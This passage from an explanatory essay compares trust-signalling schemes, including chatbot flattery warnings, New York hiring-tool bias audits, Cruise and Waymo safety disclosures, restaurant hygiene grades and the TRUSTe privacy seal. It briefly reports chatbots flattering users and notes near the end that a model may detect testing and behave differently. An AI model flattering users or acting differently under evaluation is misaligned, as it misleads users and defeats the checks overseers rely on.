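The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 by which they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only the effect on trust was statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. The strongest warning could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.20. The evidence is firmer on willingness to make amends, which the strongest warning could have increased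 by at most about 0.09, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but they did not come close to removing it.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them. Earlier research found that sales flattery can influence customers who know it is insincere.

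The researchers recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes a side. OpenAI also changed its chatbot's behaviour in April 2025, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. The withdrawal protected even users who would not have read a warning or whose trust in ChatGPT had not changed.

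## Seals, safety grades and published test results outside the laboratory

Researchers made sure that participants in the experiments saw the labels and scores, but customers of real products often have to find the results themselves.

### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the software.

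The summary must show how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial groups. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. But the city sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

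For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in autumn 2023 as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others had decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how much weight either gives to the score.

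The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for a single violation.

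A good ratio can mislead if many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose that, among applicants who gave their sex, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejects 40 of 50 women who left the question blank, the true rate for women is 52 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that such missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

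### An enforcer that looked only at those who published

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The staff also found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the department had found only one problem.

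Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. A company that had published nothing was therefore less likely to be inspected than one that had published an audit. The department agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the incentive they describe does not depend on their opinion.

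These investigations measured compliance, and nobody seems to have measured whether the audits changed applicants' trust. Any effect was probably small, because few applicants could have seen an audit. The students often failed to find one within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the 13 distinct reports the researchers collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

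The law may still have changed what some employers do. One told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. According to auditors in *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), the law had led some companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. But these employers were responding to a legal duty, not to applicants' distrust.

### Waymo and Cruise

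Robotaxis offer a better chance to study trust, because passengers can choose whether to ride and some safety results are public. In 2023, Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were carrying passengers in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel. Since 2021, federal regulators had required companies testing such cars to report crashes.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them everything.

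A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

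Cruise was suspended even though it had reported in April 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions. The suspension shows how much a regulator's confidence can matter, because a company that needs a permit can lose all its customers in a city at once, even if they all still trust it.

It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the incomplete disclosure, because the crash was serious in itself and General Motors blamed the closure on costs and growing competition. But a full account on the first day would have removed one of the regulator's reasons for the suspension.

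Waymo publishes downloadable crash data and comparisons with human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and it reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over that distance. Waymo's own researchers chose the human benchmark, but federal crash reports let outsiders check which crashes the company counts.

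Insurance claims provide another check. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found two claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Waymo staff helped write the study, so it was not fully independent, but Swiss Re supplied the figures for human drivers from its own claims records.

These results cover too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would probably have been involved in only one or two over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. For example, Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

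### Why riders trust robotaxis more

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and 61% were afraid to ride in one. The market research company J.D. Power found in the same year that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi had confidence in the technology, compared with about a fifth of those who had not.

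That gap could exist even if no ride had ever changed anyone's mind. Suppose 31 of a city's 100 residents trust robotaxis from the start. Fifteen of them take a ride, as do five of the 69 who do not trust the cars. Then 15 of the 20 riders (75%) trust robotaxis, compared with 16 of the 80 non-riders (20%). Riders may also be younger, richer or keener on new technology than non-riders, and a survey of users may miss passengers who hated their first trip.

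Waymo's waiting list could have supported a better study. Nearly 300,000 people had signed up in San Francisco before the company opened the service to everyone in June 2024. All of them wanted to ride, so researchers could have compared trust among people Waymo had admitted and people still waiting, as long as the order of admission was unrelated to trust.

Even that study would measure the effect of riding, not of Waymo's safety data. One smooth trip is poor evidence of safety, since a driver who crashed once every 100,000 miles would complete 99.995% of five-mile trips without a crash. To measure the data's effect, researchers would have to show the data to some people and not to others, and compare how many in each group booked a ride.

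### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Economists have studied how published test results affect customers' choices much more closely in older markets. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to turn its hygiene inspection scores into letter grades for display in restaurant windows: A for 90 to 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored lower got a card showing their score.

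*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and quarterly revenue at 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. The county had long inspected restaurants at unpredictable times, so some received a grade months before others. Those still waiting served as a comparison group for revenue. Cities within the county also began requiring restaurants to display their grades on different dates.

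Before hygiene grades were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. Customers had apparently already cared about hygiene but had not been able to see it. Inspection scores also rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

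Some of the rise in scores may have come from more lenient inspectors. Scores followed a smooth distribution before grading began, but afterwards an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought the more likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, rather than that managers aimed for 90 and stopped there. According to Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure rules, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of grading to 83% by 2003.

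To check whether kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie examined hospital records and found a 20% fall in admissions for foodborne illness. This became the study's most famous result, and officials and commentators elsewhere often cited it in debates about grading, but it has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and that illness then fell across the region. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produced the same apparent effect.

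In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of southern California, though it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. This is possible, but the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades changed where people ate is stronger than the evidence that they prevented illness.

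### Where and how customers see a grade

Customers saw the card in the window as they were choosing where to eat. Placement also mattered in a later project with San Francisco and the review website Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. It also made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning, which suggests some of them improved their hygiene.

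Voluntary grades are harder to interpret. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a restaurant manager decides just before each inspection whether the county will post the grade online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that managers agreed in 58% of cases, and that 49% of the restaurants that declined would have earned an A. The best A-grade restaurants were less likely to agree than weaker A-grade restaurants. Bederson and colleagues think they declined in order to stand apart from mediocre restaurants eager to show off a grade. A customer who assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade was dirty would often have been wrong, and the same may be true of assuming the worst about AI companies that don't publish safety test results.

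Before Los Angeles restaurants were graded on hygiene, concern for their reputation had helped keep them clean, but not enough. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encouraged restaurants to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share. Hygiene still improved significantly once the grades were introduced. A small software company that builds on a famous developer's AI model might be similarly tempted to rely on the developer's reputation and skimp on its own tests.

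Grades are only as reliable as the inspections behind them. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold websites a privacy seal to display on pages where customers entered personal details. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, among about half a million popular websites. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs signed up to websites with new email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed any software on offer to check it for spyware.

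In its tests, SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for sites' popularity and complexity.

TRUSTe's seal attracted bad websites rather than making websites worse, because bad sites had the most to gain from looking respectable and could get the seal easily. TRUSTe charged applicants up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on what they said about themselves. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe therefore failed to make the seal harder for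 bad firms to get than for good ones, which would have made it informative.

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. A scheme could do both and still certify too many bad sites. A fairer defence is that the seal concerned privacy policies and set no limits on junk mail or spyware, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But Edelman argues that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, as people in the Swiss label experiment seem to have done. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, though the company's tests did not depend on who held a seal.

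A stricter seal from BBBOnLine, part of a network of American business bureaus, seemed to do better. Three of its 287 sites (1%) failed, but with so few sites, there would be about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures even if they were no better than the rest. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, which made it slow, and it eventually closed the programme to new sites after few had joined.

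TRUSTe's early members did better in SiteAdvisor's later tests. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so bad sites can profit for years from a reputation that good ones built. TRUSTe itself faced no penalty until 2014, when the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks and it agreed to pay $200,000.

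### Which scheme AI certificates resemble

| Scheme | Who must take part | What customers can compare | Where they see it | Who chooses and pays the examiner | Penalty for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Every restaurant, once its city adopted the rule | Grades on one scale | At the door | The county runs inspections | Lost customers; closure in the worst cases |
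| TRUSTe's privacy seal | Volunteers | Seal or no seal | On sign-up pages | The website | Withdrawal, in theory |
| Local Law 144 audits | Employers that decide the law covers them | Impact ratios | Somewhere on the employer's website | The employer | None under this law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Volunteers | Certificate or none | Wherever the company shows it | The company | Loss of the certificate |
| Digital Trust Label | Volunteers | Label or none | On the product's website | The company | Loss of the label |

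On most of these conditions, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Digital Trust Label are closer to TRUSTe's seal than to the restaurant grades, but they are not necessarily as lax, since both require outside audits. It is not yet known whether they attract better or worse companies than average. Researchers could find out as Edelman did, by running the same tests on products with and without a certificate.

Local Law 144 required disclosure, as the restaurant grades did, but left out much of what made the grades work. Diners could not miss the card, and restaurants could not exempt themselves or choose their inspectors. The EU's AI Act will require assessments of high-risk AI systems, but developers will assess many of these systems themselves. Like restaurant grading, Gray Swan's public tracker runs the same tests on many models without waiting for developers to apply. But people do not see a model's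 score when they open a chatbot on their phones.

An AI inspector also has a harder job than a hygiene inspector. County inspectors arrive unannounced, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Kitchens are similar enough to be checked against one list of violations, such as unsafe food temperatures or signs of cockroaches, whereas a hiring tool and a medical chatbot need different tests. A single letter grade for both would be easy to read but not very informative. Grades would be easier to compare within one use, such as hiring tools or robotaxis.

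Customers or governments could impose penalties. Restaurants with a C grade lost a little revenue, and California withdrew Cruise's right to operate there. Job applicants can rarely impose penalties as customers do, so for hiring tools a minimum impact ratio or a ban on tools that fail would probably do more than a clearer label.
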